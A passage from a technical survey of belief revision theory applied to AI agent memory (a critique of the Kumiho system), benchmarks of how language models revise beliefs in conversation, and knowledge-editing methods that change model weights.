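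The content of a version is a set of atoms. Each atom has three parts, an item, a field and a value, as in ⟨color-pref, summary, "warm tones"⟩. Park treats different atoms as logically independent, so no atom implies or contradicts another. The belief base consists of the content of every version that has a tag:

B(τ) = ⋃ φ(τ(t)), for all tags t

Here τ(t) is the version that tag t points to, and φ gives that version's content. The agent changes its beliefs by changing tags:

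- To revise by p, it writes a new version of an item containing p, links this to the old version as its replacement, and moves the "current" tag to it.
- To contract by p, it finds every tagged version whose content includes p and removes the tags. It can also mark the whole item as deprecated, which hides the item from searches.

The old versions stay in the graph in both cases, so a person can always inspect them.

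The definition of the belief base has a flaw that is easy to fix. In one of Park's examples, an item about API design has three versions. The first is "Use REST for public API" and the third is "Use gRPC internally". The tag "current" points to the third version and "initial" to the first. Since the definition includes every tagged version, the agent still believes the first, which it has replaced twice. The base should include only versions tagged "current".

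### From warm tones to cool tones

Park illustrates revision with two items. One records that the user prefers warm tones, and the other that the agent has chosen an earth-tone palette. A link shows that the palette depends on the colour preference. The user then says that they now prefer cool tones, and the agent responds in four steps:

1. It writes a second version of the colour item, containing "cool tones".
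2. It links this version to the first as its replacement.
3. It moves the "current" tag to the second version. The first version now has no tag, so "warm tones" leaves the belief base.
4. It follows the links to find beliefs that the change might affect, and finds the palette.

The palette stays in the base until the agent decides what to do about it, whereas Tether would have withheld it automatically. If the change of preference turns out to be a misunderstanding, the agent can move the tag back to the first version.

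This is sensible behaviour, but it violates Vacuity. "Warm tones" and "cool tones" are different atoms, which Park assumes are consistent with each other. Vacuity therefore requires the agent to keep both, but in the example the agent drops one. Park's proof relies on the claim that no tag has to move when the new belief contradicts nothing, but Park defines revision so that it always moves a tag.

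The proof of Consistency assumes that different atoms cannot contradict each other. Under that assumption, Kumiho's belief base is always consistent, but so is the base of a system that never removes anything. Park drops the assumption when discussing a real case in which a user's favourite colour changed from blue to black, saying that Vacuity did not apply because the new belief contradicted the old one. If "blue" and "black" contradict each other, the proof of Consistency fails, and if they are independent, Vacuity did apply.

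Park also says that Kumiho satisfies the Levi identity. To learn "cool tones" this way, the agent would first contract by "not cool tones". The base contains only atoms, so no version contains that negation, and the contraction removes nothing. The agent would then add "cool tones" while still holding the old belief. Kumiho's revision is therefore not derived from its contraction, and what Park proves about deletion does not carry over to replacement.

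### Deleting one fact from a shared version

Park's statement of Relevance leaves out the part that makes it stronger than Core-retainment, so the two propositions about deletion both state Core-retainment.

Kumiho does not always satisfy even core-retainment. Suppose one version contains two atoms, p ("Ana works full time") and u ("Ana's birthday is 3 May"). When the agent gives up p, it removes the tag from the version, which removes u from the base too. Core-retainment allows this only if some set of stored atoms does not imply p but does once u is added. No such set exists, because the atoms are independent. A set of them implies p only if it contains p, so adding u never changes whether it implies p.

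In the proof, Park concedes that adding the second atom does not imply the first, but argues that the removal is still justified because the two atoms were in the same version. However, Core-retainment is about what an entry implies, and an agent should not forget a birthday because it was written down next to a fact about work.

In Kumiho, several atoms normally share a version. By default, a version holds everything the agent has recorded about an item, and even a version with a single fact also has atoms for its topics and keywords. When one fact changes, the agent has to copy the others into the new version, and it loses any it forgets to copy. Park also supports storing one belief per item, as recommended earlier for notes in general.

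If each item contributes only one atom to the base, giving up p removes p and nothing else, so Core-retainment holds. Relevance in its full form holds too. But then Kumiho also satisfies Recovery, the postulate that Park says it violates. The proof is short and applies to any base B of independent atoms, however the system works:

1. A set of independent atoms implies the atom p only if it contains p, so p is the only entry that ever helps to imply p.
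2. By Core-retainment, giving up p therefore removes no other entry: B \ {p} ⊆ B ÷ p.
3. Adding p back restores the whole base: B ⊆ (B ÷ p) ∪ {p} = (B ÷ p) + p.

So when an agent deletes an atom, Kumiho cannot both satisfy Core-retainment and violate Recovery. Park correctly points out that Core-retainment does not imply Recovery for belief bases in general. In the Cleopatra case, for instance, two separate entries implied the sentence that the reader gave up. This cannot happen with an atom, because only one entry can imply it.

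Park's counterexample to Recovery uses a version of an item that contains three beliefs. When the agent gives up one belief, it loses all three, and adding that belief back does not restore the other two. But Core-retainment also fails in this kind of case. The example also conflicts with Park's definition of expansion, under which a new version copies the content of the item's previous version. Under that definition, adding the belief back to the same item would restore all three.

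An operation that never removes anything satisfies both Relevance and Core-retainment, so neither guarantees that a deletion works. Success for contraction does, but it is not among the postulates that Park claims Kumiho satisfies. To contract by a sentence, Kumiho searches for versions that explicitly contain it, so if p and p→q are in separate versions, contracting by q removes neither. Park describes this as a deliberate choice to keep deletion fast. The problem does not arise in the formal account, which treats "Ana works full time" and "full-time staff have dental insurance" as two independent atoms. But a language model that reads both notes will still conclude that Ana has dental insurance.

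### Park's defence

Park anticipates the complaint that a logic of independent atoms is too weak to be interesting. Park replies that the weakness is deliberate because an agent's memory mostly stores, retrieves and versions separate facts. For Park, the new finding is that an architecture chosen for practical reasons matches conditions that philosophers and logicians have studied for four decades.

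Because its logic is weak, Kumiho avoids the slow entailment checks that partial meet and kernel contraction need. Revising takes a small, fixed number of changes to the graph, and deleting takes one pass through the tags.

A weak logic makes Core-retainment harder to satisfy. When an entry helps to imply fewer sentences, the agent has fewer reasons to remove it. If the entries are independent atoms, the agent may give up p only by removing p alone.

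Park also argues that the weak logic avoids Flouris's impossibility result for description logics. But Recovery alone causes that impossibility, so a system that rejects Recovery doesn't need a weak logic to avoid it.

The rest of the defence is about restoring beliefs. Kumiho keeps every version and a dated record of every tag, so an agent can look up what it believed last Tuesday or return to it by moving a tag. Park considers this better than Recovery because the restoration is deliberate and leaves a trace. This is right for undoing a mistake, but it doesn't excuse the loss of Ana's birthday, because somebody has to notice the loss first. Moving the tag back would also restore the belief that she works full time, which the agent meant to give up. To get only the birthday back, the agent has to write a new version.

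### One value per slot

The account needs a rule that makes "warm tones" and "cool tones" conflict. The simplest one allows each field of an item, or slot, to have only one value at a time. For an item i, a field f and any two different values v and v′, this means:

¬(⟨i, f, v⟩ ∧ ⟨i, f, v′⟩)

The agent never gives these sentences up, so they can be part of Cn instead of the base. "Warm tones" then implies "not cool tones", and Vacuity no longer requires the agent to keep "warm tones" when it adds "cool tones". The Levi identity also works if contraction removes entries that imply a sentence as well as entries that state it. Giving up "not cool tones" removes "warm tones", and the agent can then add the new preference. The agent can still find the entry to remove quickly, because it is whatever the slot contains.

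| | Several atoms in a version | One atom per item | One atom per item, one value per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity, when a new value replaces an old one | fails | fails | holds |
| Core-retainment, when the agent gives up an atom | fails | holds | holds |
| Recovery, when the agent gives up an atom | fails | holds | holds |

With this rule, Recovery also fails in cases where it should. Suppose the slot for Ana's home contains Seattle, which implies that she doesn't live in Boston. If the agent stops being sure that she doesn't live in Boston, it has to give up Seattle. If it later learns that she doesn't live in Boston, it should not conclude that she lives in Seattle, and it won't. This is a better argument against Recovery than an example in which the agent loses facts because they were stored together.

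Park lists "at most one active preference per topic" among the things that Kumiho's logic cannot express, and warns that adding such features would bring Flouris's problem back. Adding the slot rule would not bring it back, because the rule uses only "not" and "and", which the logic already has. Classical propositional logic with some extra fixed assumptions still allows contractions that satisfy all six AGM postulates.

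The rule has practical drawbacks, because somebody must decide which slots can have only one value. A person has one date of birth but may have two homes and several allergies, and an agent that applied the rule to allergies would delete a peanut allergy when it learned of a milk allergy. According to its documentation, memware, a small open-source memory for agents, applies the rule to all its facts, so a new value for the same subject and relation replaces the old one. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a more selective commercial service, in which a newer fact replaces an older one on the same topic, but events, such as a software deployment, accumulate and never conflict.

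The agent must also put each new statement in the right slot. If it files one preference under "color-pref" and a conflicting one under "palette-taste", the rule doesn't detect the conflict. Park acknowledges a related limit on Extensionality. The proof covers only atoms already in the graph, and the agent may record the same belief differently on different days.

Storing values as ordinary sentences causes further problems. Park gives the example of a user who seems to prefer cool tones but mentioned warm tones for the bedroom. Kumiho would store both preferences in a single summary. If the user later wants a white bedroom, the new summary replaces the whole old one, including the general preference, unless the agent copies that part. A rule about single slots also cannot detect that a broken leg casts doubt on a daily bicycle commute. Detecting this would require rules connecting different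 slots, and the agent would then have to check what follows from what, which Kumiho was designed to avoid.

### What the tests measure

Park ran 49 automated scenarios covering the seven postulates that Kumiho is supposed to satisfy. Each sets up a new graph, revises or deletes something, and checks the result. Some are meant to be difficult, such as ten revisions of the same item in quick succession, items called "color" and "colour", and a chain of four beliefs that depend on one another. Kumiho passed all 49.

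This is good evidence that the software handles tags as Park intended, at least in these cases, but poor evidence that it satisfies the postulates. The counterexamples above are simpler than many of the scenarios. By Park's definitions, storing two facts in one version and deleting one violates Core-retainment, so the suite must either leave this case out or use a check looser than the postulate. Likewise, a strict check of Vacuity would fail whenever a new atom replaced an old one.

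The question-answering benchmark LoCoMo does not test revision because, as Park notes, it does not require a system to detect contradictions or replace old beliefs. It asks questions about long conversations and scores answers by their word overlap with the expected answers. Kumiho scored 0.447 on its 1,540 ordinary questions, which Park calls the highest reported result. But Park's own figures for a competing system, Memobase, average 0.461 when weighted by the number of questions in each category.

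Kumiho also refused to answer 97.5% of 446 trick questions about things that nobody had said. Park attributes this to the belief revision architecture, since the graph contains no invented facts for the model to repeat. But a plain transcript contains no invented facts either. The scoring only checks for refusal phrases, so a system that refused every question would have scored 100%.

Kumiho's most impressive result is on LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether a system remembers something relevant when the wording gives no hint of it. For example, Joanna decides to quit sugar, and much later someone mentions indulging in new desserts. Kumiho answered 93.3% of 401 such cases correctly, though the benchmark's developers got a figure in the mid-80s when they repeated the test. The best published baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro given the whole conversation, scored 45.7%.

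An earlier version of Kumiho scored 61.6% on 200 of these cases. Park then added several features, including one that predicts which future situations a memory might matter in when the system stores it. These features improve search and have no connection with the postulates. The test also gives credit for bringing up old statements, so a store that never withdrew anything could do well on it. Park says the critical missing test is one where the right answer depends on correct belief revision, and suggests the conflict questions in MemoryAgentBench. But those questions mostly reward accepting the newest statement, as described earlier.

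### Other systems that refer to AGM

Developers of some smaller projects also say their systems follow AGM, and the evidence so far comes from their own documentation. AGM-R, a program of about 700 lines, checks six classes of AGM postulates after each operation, whereas Kumiho has no such check at runtime. When AGM-R retracts a belief, it also retracts everything derived from that belief. But it compares sentences only by their exact text, so it would treat "Ana lives in Boston" and "Ana's home is in Boston" as unrelated. Its developers leave paraphrases to a separate commercial product.

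mnemebrain is said to follow "AGM minimal change", which its documentation explains as retracting the smallest set of evidence that restores consistency. A designer can choose whether to retract by recency, confidence or entrenchment. Removing the smallest possible set is stricter than anything in AGM or in Hansson's postulates, since even Relevance permits larger losses. Elsewhere the developers describe a different response to conflict. If a user said that they avoid meat and then ate steak, mnemebrain marks "user is vegetarian" as both supported and refuted, and leaves the agent to think about it. StateFuse does something similar, which postpones the retraction that AGM revision requires.

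Mnemebrain's developers report that the full system scored 100% on their own benchmark of 48 tasks, compared with 29% for Mem0. Every retrieval-based system scored zero on detecting contradictions, which the developers attribute to those systems' architectures being unable to represent a contradiction. That part of the benchmark mainly tests whether a system has the feature mnemebrain was built around.

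### What the model reads

Park's proofs are about the belief base, but a language model receives only what a search of it returns. *Operative Contexts*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, distinguishes an agent's stored memory from its "operative context", the information that guides its behaviour. The stored memory can satisfy every postulate while the operative context still contains a belief that the agent has given up.

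When the user's favourite colour changed from blue to black in Kumiho, the "latest" tag moved to the new version, so the base should have contained only "black". But a search for "favorite color" returned both versions and ranked the old one higher (4.70 against 3.27). By Park's definition, a search should return only versions that have a tag. However, the filter Park describes excludes only deprecated items, and the old version belonged to an item still in use. Kumiho relies on an instruction in the agent's prompt to prefer the more recent of two conflicting memories.

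Such an instruction may not be enough, especially for a weak model. Turowski (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four statements, including the current answer to a question. When one of the three unrelated statements was replaced with an outdated answer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, and the larger Qwen3-14B's fell from 100% to 87.8%. Raising the limit on search results from 64 to 512 tokens also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, from 45% to 32%, although the results always included the newest statement. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the difference between them suggests that stronger models would make fewer such mistakes. In Kumiho's case, the new version also had a summary, "User's favorite color is black (previously blue)", which showed how the two results were related.

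## How language models revise beliefs within a conversation

A language model has to reconcile what a memory system returns with the rest of the conversation, and in many systems a model also decides what to write back to memory. A tester can only tell the model things, ask it questions, and treat the answers as its beliefs, because the model keeps no list of beliefs to inspect.

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early benchmark of this kind. In a typical item, a model reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It concludes that she will study late. It then reads that she will study late if the library stays open, which gives it a reason to doubt the conclusion. In other items, the extra premise gives no such reason, and the model should keep its conclusion. Belief-R only adds premises,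 so it doesn't test contraction or most of the postulates.

### Testing the postulates one at a time

Each postulate suggests a simple test. Suppose a model has read that Ana lives in Seattle, that she has only one home, and that her birthday is 3 May.

| Postulate | Tell the model | Then check |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Ana lives in Boston | Does it say that she lives in Boston? |
| Consistency | Ana lives in Boston | Does it deny that she also lives in Seattle? |
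| Extensionality | Ana's home is in Boston | Does it give the same answers as with the first wording? |
| Vacuity | Ben owns a dog | Does it still believe everything it did before? |
| Inclusion | Ben owns a dog | Does it avoid new beliefs that do not follow, such as that Ana likes dogs? |
| Preservation | Ana lives in Boston | Does it still know her birthday? |

*AGM-Bench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests whether language models satisfy these six postulates and Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. It uses 2,400 synthetic scenarios and seven models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both released in January 2025. All seven usually satisfied Success and Consistency but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation.

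*AGM-Bench* uses two of these names differently from the theory. It glosses Inclusion as minimal change, whereas in the theory Inclusion limits what a reasoner may add. It uses "Preservation" to mean that unrelated beliefs stay as they were, but the term is normally another name for Vacuity, as *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) notes. The six AGM postulates do not require unrelated beliefs to survive a conflict, since they allow a reasoner to forget everything except the new sentence. A model that forgets Ana's birthday when it learns that she has moved may therefore satisfy AGM, but it would maintain a memory store poorly. For belief sets, the nearest equivalent to the benchmark's "Preservation" is a principle that Rohit Parikh proposed in 1999, which *Predictive Modelling of Human Reasoning Using AGM Belief Revision* summarizes as revising only the part of a belief set that the new information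 affects. For belief bases, the equivalent is Relevance.

When the models had to revise several times, they kept retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

### Taking away one of two reasons

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, examined the second mistake more closely. They gave ten open-weight models a question, let them answer, withdrew part of the evidence, and asked the same question again. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if there is none, the one with the highest score. In one item, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the right answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, but the right answer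 is still B because B also has the highest score. In the matching item, A and B swap scores, so the answer should change to A after the withdrawal.

The models answered the first question correctly almost every time. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% correct when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay. These figures are consistent with a crude strategy of crossing out the candidate who has lost priority and choosing the better of the other two, which is always right when the answer should change and always wrong when it should stay. OLMo-3-7B nearly followed this strategy, with 98.9% and 0.2%. But the models differed widely when the answer should stay, with Qwen3-32B getting 97.8% right and Qwen3-14B only 17.1%.

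Park and colleagues adapted three older datasets in the same way:

- In bAbI, the model reads where people have moved and says where someone is now. Withdrawing the latest report about Mary should send her back to her previous location, while withdrawing an earlier report should make no difference.
- In FOLIO, the model judges whether a conclusion follows. "Milo is an animal" follows from "every cat is an animal" and "Milo is a cat". It no longer follows without the premise about Milo, but it survives the withdrawal of "Anna is a teacher".
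- In ProofWriter, a conclusion can have several independent proofs. For example, Anne is quiet because blue people are quiet and she is blue, and also because kind people are quiet and she is kind.

The table shows average accuracy when models answered directly and when they first wrote a short explanation, a technique known as chain-of-thought.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, with explanation | Should change, with explanation |
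|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

Explanations helped considerably in cases where the answer should stay the same, but many errors remained. The FOLIO figures cover little variety, because the test's 500 base cases come from only 24 originals with names and wording changed.

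The ProofWriter example has the same structure as the notes about Ana's dental insurance (q), which followed both from her job (p) and from her union membership (r). Giving up p leaves {p→q, r, r→q}, and q still follows. A model that also stops believing q has treated giving up one reason as giving up the conclusion. It may have either dropped r as well, which violates Relevance, or kept r and failed to infer q, which violates Closure. In the priority task, asking for B's score after the withdrawal could distinguish these cases.

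Classical consequence (Cn) gives no answer to the priority task, because withdrawing "B has priority" does not establish that nobody has priority. The model has to assume that nobody has priority unless told otherwise. Doyle's truth maintenance system could represent this with a second reason for choosing B, whose inlist contains "B has the highest score" and whose outlist contains "someone has priority". That reason becomes valid when the first one fails, so the choice of B stays in.

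### Whether the conversation invites a new answer

Changing the answer may be reasonable, since people seldom take back a remark and then repeat their question unless they think the answer may be different. Makinson made a similar point about conversational context in the debate over Recovery. "Withdraw 'B has priority'" might also sound like removing B from the contest, and some of the models' explanations fit this reading. In one item, Gemma-3-27B stated the rule about scores correctly and then chose a candidate with 774 points as the highest, although the candidate who had lost priority had 837.

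Telling models to ignore the cue helped only slightly more than telling them to be careful, which suggests that the cue is not the main cause of the problem. Park and colleagues tested both kinds of instruction on five of the models. One instruction read "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred." Together with a similar instruction, it raised accuracy on the priority task from 54.9% to 64.3% in cases where the answer should stay the same. General advice to read carefully and answer accurately, which did not mention the withdrawal, raised it to 61.9%. Across all four tasks, accuracy rose by 1.8 points with the instructions to ignore the cue and by 1.4 with the general advice.

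The bAbI results also count against the reply. If the models were changing their answers to oblige the user, they should have done so when the user withdrew the latest report about Mary, but they often failed to change their answers correctly. Repeating the question without withdrawing anything would be a useful further control.

The reply shows that changing an answer in a chat can be rational. It matters less for agent memory, where the retraction may come from a database rather than from a person with expectations about the answer. An agent makes a mistake if it drops a sound belief about Ana's insurance because the store has marked one supporting note as withdrawn, whatever a person would have meant by the same words.

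### Keeping a conclusion that should go

In other tests, some models change their beliefs too little. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generate conversations about made-up things with names such as "Kitylu", so that a model cannot answer from general knowledge. The model receives default rules, which hold unless there is an exception, and then new facts one at a time. After each fact, it says whether a certain conclusion holds and whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or made no difference.

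GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time when a new fact defeated a conclusion it believed, compared with about 97% when the new fact supported the conclusion. GPT-5-mini recognized 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but it answered the question about the conclusion itself correctly in only 20.3% of these cases.

This is compatible with the high scores for Success in *AGM-Bench*. A test of Success checks whether a model accepts the new sentence, which it can do without following through on the consequences. The case also resembles the cyclist with the broken leg, since the exception defeats an inference from the stored facts without contradicting any of them. Under Vacuity, a model could keep all its premises here, but it still has to stop drawing the old conclusion.

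In a task about categories and subcategories, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant facts, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model can thus be very good at keeping unrelated beliefs but very bad at giving up the ones that new evidence defeats, and a test that measured only stability would still rank it near the top.

The same model can also make both kinds of mistake. In the study by Park and colleagues, Qwen3-4B answering directly got 91.0% right on FOLIO when the conclusion should become unknown, but only 15.4% on ProofWriter. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) found something similar in a much smaller test of 20 short episodes, where the same model got none right when the support for a ProofWriter conclusion disappeared. The claim that models treat giving up a reason as giving up the conclusion therefore describes the priority and FOLIO results well, but does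 not hold in general.

The order of questions also affects what a model appears to believe. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked whether the conclusion held before asking what effect the new fact had. With that order, the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 handled supporting and defeating facts about equally well on default rules, but it did 26 points worse on the defeating ones when the order was reversed. A tester who treats the model's answers as its belief set would have to attribute different beliefs to it depending on which question came first.

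Sadhu and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-32B, both with and without longer reasoning, and found that reasoning largely removed the bias. Without it, the model was 67 points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones, and it kept its first answer in 48% of conversations on default rules where the answer should have changed. With reasoning, these figures fell to about 1 point and 3%. The rapid decline of reasoning models in *AGM-Bench* may therefore reflect a weakness of early models or particular scenarios rather than a general effect of reasoning.

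### Restoring what a correction brings back

A correction can require a model to recover a possibility it had ruled out, which is called liberation. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the model tries to identify a hidden rule about triples of numbers. If the model learns that (3, 8, 1) satisfies the rule, it should rule out "the numbers are in ascending order". If the user later says that this record was wrong and the triple does not satisfy the rule, ascending order becomes possible again because the evidence against it is gone.

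Qwen3.5-9B failed on 60% of such corrections, where failing means getting at least one of three attempts wrong. Xu and colleagues then wrote a prompt that explained the procedure in detail, including the need to reconsider candidates that the old evidence had excluded, but the failure rate rose to 69%. Failures also became more common as more turns separated the original record from its correction. Three larger models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, had error rates between 20% and 47% on 135 examples that included irrelevant remarks.

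Training worked far better than prompting in both studies. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for listing the correct candidates, which reduced the failure rate from 60% to 8%. The same training also reduced failures on a different task, diagnosing faults in circuits, from 62.7% to 21.4%. Park and colleagues trained five models on examples with correct answers. In cases where the answer should stay the same, accuracy on the priority task rose to about 99% for every model, but training on that task alone raised accuracy in such cases on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points on average. The skill may have transferred better in the study by Xu and colleagues because both of its tasks involve crossing candidates off a list. A model trained to revise correctly in one format may still need testing in the format its memory uses.

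### Stronger models and explicit dependencies

The ten models in the withdrawal study date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest has 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading models. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) gives some evidence of rapid progress. Its benchmark contains formal systems of facts, rules, exceptions and priorities, and a program computes which claims a reasoner should accept. In one of its twelve tasks, the model must identify which claims change status after an update. Across all twelve, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 34.5% of the problems at its best setting, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash fully solved only 57.5% of the problems about why a claim had failed, and its overall score fell from 88.1% on the simplest third of the levels to 76.5% on the most complex. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary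 models.

Nearly all of these problems use formal notation, which makes the dependencies explicit. In an ordinary conversation, the model also has to work out the dependencies itself. When Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on their problems, its success rate on new ones rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, but its score on Belief-R did not improve. Both before and after training, it almost never gave up a Belief-R conclusion when it should have.

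An agent can avoid part of the problem by not asking the model to judge each belief separately. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) tests agents when the user changes the request partway through a job, and they must decide which completed steps to keep, repair or discard. Some steps need several inputs, and some inputs have alternative sources. In a third of cases, a step failed only because something it depended on had failed, and models that judged one step at a time kept too much in these cases. Giving GPT-4o more information cut its violations from 30 to 2, but it still recovered only about half of the work it could have saved. With a structured procedure to work through the dependencies, all three models tested matched an exact solver and committed no violations.

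## Whether edits to model weights obey the postulates

Changing the notes in an agent's memory doesn't change what the model learned in training. If the model learned that Olaf Scholz is chancellor of Germany, an agent can store a note that Friedrich Merz now holds the office, but the model may still give the old answer whenever a search misses the note. Knowledge editing tries to change the answer by editing the model's weights. Researchers in the field often describe the aim as a model that takes in the new fact and stays logically consistent, which is also the aim of belief revision.

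### How an edit works

Most methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, chancellor, Olaf Scholz). An edit request supplies a new object, such as Friedrich Merz. The edited model should then complete "The chancellor of Germany is" with "Friedrich Merz", and its unrelated completions should stay the same.

Locate-and-edit methods change a small part of the network. The best known is ROME, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced for editing one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT can edit many facts together. These methods work in three steps:

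1. They find the word and the layer of the network where a change has most effect on the answer. The word is usually the last one in the subject's name.
2. They search for a vector m that would produce the new answer if the layer gave it as output at that word.
3. They change the layer's weights W by an amount Δ, so that the layer turns its usual input k into m.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give a formula for the third step that covers many of these methods. For a single edit, the method chooses the Δ that minimizes

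‖(W + Δ)k − m‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The vectors kⱼ are the layer's inputs for a sample of other facts, and λ sets how much those facts count. The first term is a numerical version of Success, and the second penalizes changes to other beliefs. Neither term accounts for what follows from the new fact.

Synthetic document fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the new fact is true. A language model then writes 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and academic papers. The model being edited trains on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

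### Testing beliefs that nobody has listed

Relevance and Core-retainment apply to stored entries, but weights contain no list of sentences, so it is unclear what these postulates would apply to. As in a conversation, a tester has to use the model's answers as a rough substitute for the belief set K, here by comparing its answers before and after the edit.

It is also unclear whether every model has beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they lead to bad predictions. They think further training for truthfulness can turn such states into beliefs. On this view, norms of consistency may apply to a chatbot but not to the raw model it came from, and several editing experiments use raw models such as GPT2-XL.

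Each postulate has a rough counterpart among the behavioural tests in editing research. The examples assume an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English.

| Postulate | Measurement | Question for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Efficacy | Does the model now give "English" as her mother tongue? |
| Consistency | Negation and true-or-false questions | Does it avoid also denying that her mother tongue is English? |
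| Extensionality | Paraphrases | Does it give the same answer to the question in other words? |
| Inclusion and Vacuity | Locality, also called specificity | Are its answers about other people unchanged? |
| Closure | Reversed and multi-hop questions | Does it accept what follows from the new fact? |
| Success for contraction | Unlearning | Has it stopped believing the old fact? |
| Postulates for repeated revision | Sequential edits | Does the edit survive later ones? |
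| Recovery | Reversal | Does undoing the edit bring back the old answers? |

### Twelve problems and an artificial world

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, gave the first full account of editing as a problem of belief revision. They describe twelve open problems in three groups:

- **What an edit should achieve.** The right response to new information depends on the model's background beliefs. A request may be compatible with many possible worlds, or have consequences that nobody can work out, and it usually comes without a source or context. Keeping beliefs coherent also uses computation that an agent could spend on its other goals.
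- **How to test an edit.** People find it hard to say how probable one fact makes another. Some benchmark claims are too vague to be true or false, such as "Los Angeles is known for its food". Most benchmarks also replace true answers with false ones, although the practical purpose of editing is usually to correct errors.
- **Whether there are beliefs to edit.** A model may simulate many authors who disagree, or store text like a database that nobody expects to be consistent. Its training may never have taught it to revise beliefs. It can also express confidence in two ways, through the probability of its words or by saying "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change only one of them.

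Because real facts are difficult to label, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) from facts in the database Wikidata. In five pairs of relations, one fact makes another more likely, as when where someone studied affects their probable occupation. They trained a small language model on this corpus from scratch, and fitted a separate statistical model to the same sentences to calculate the correct probabilities before and after each edit.

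In one case, the edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. Suppose that 70% of that university's former students in the corpus are politicians, compared with 10% at her old school. (These figures are invented for illustration.) If the edit makes it 95% likely that she studied in San Salvador, and 5% likely that she went to her old school, the probability that she is a politician should be

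0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67

The most likely occupation for Coates did change in the experiment, from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited language model didn't follow.

Hase and colleagues ran 5,000 such tests, using a light form of fine-tuning that performs about as well as ROME. The model gave the requested answer every time, and its accuracy on other subjects hardly changed. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question about the same subject, the model was right only 1% of the time.

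The edited model also failed tests of simple logic. After an edit taught it where Coates studied, it did not label the sentence stating this as true. The edit only partly explains the failure, because the model had handled "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" incoherently before any edit. It had only 83 million parameters, and a larger model might do better.

### What an edit request leaves open

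The 1% figure is arguably less disastrous than it looks, because an edit request doesn't determine which other beliefs should change. If a model is edited to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could treat both as American, both as Canadian, or both as from somewhere else. An editor who has one of these in mind can't count the others as errors.

The reply also applies to Coates. The calculation bases her probable occupation only on where she studied, which treats the model like the agent that had inferred Ana's time zone from her city. But the corpus also contains sentences that state people's occupations directly, so the model could instead resemble the agent that found the time zone in a calendar and rightly kept it after giving up the city. The AGM postulates don't require a new occupation either, because studying in San Salvador only makes a career in politics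 more likely. The 1% is a failure by the rules of the artificial world, where occupation does depend on education, but it doesn't show that the model broke a postulate.

The triple in an edit request also looks the same whether the edit corrects a mistake or records a change in the world. After an edit from Scholz to Merz, the model should still believe that Scholz was chancellor in 2023, but after an edit that corrects a date of birth, it should give up the old date entirely.

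Slocum and colleagues deal with this by making the request more detailed. One of their false facts is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which leaves open whether a year on Earth would have a different length. Their description of the imaginary world can settle such questions before training starts. In the theory's terms, the editor revises by a long conjunction instead of one sentence. This makes the test fairer, but somebody has to decide what follows from the false fact.

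Many failures cannot be excused this way. Whatever else changes, a model that has accepted a new fact should be able to state it in different words, avoid calling it false, and keep its beliefs about unrelated matters. Research since 2024 has found that edited models often fail these simpler requirements.

### Whether the model accepts the new fact

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, applied six editing methods to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. After the edits, the model answered 38.5% of them correctly on average, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. Results differed widely between methods, with ROME reaching 58.5% and GRACE only 1.2%.

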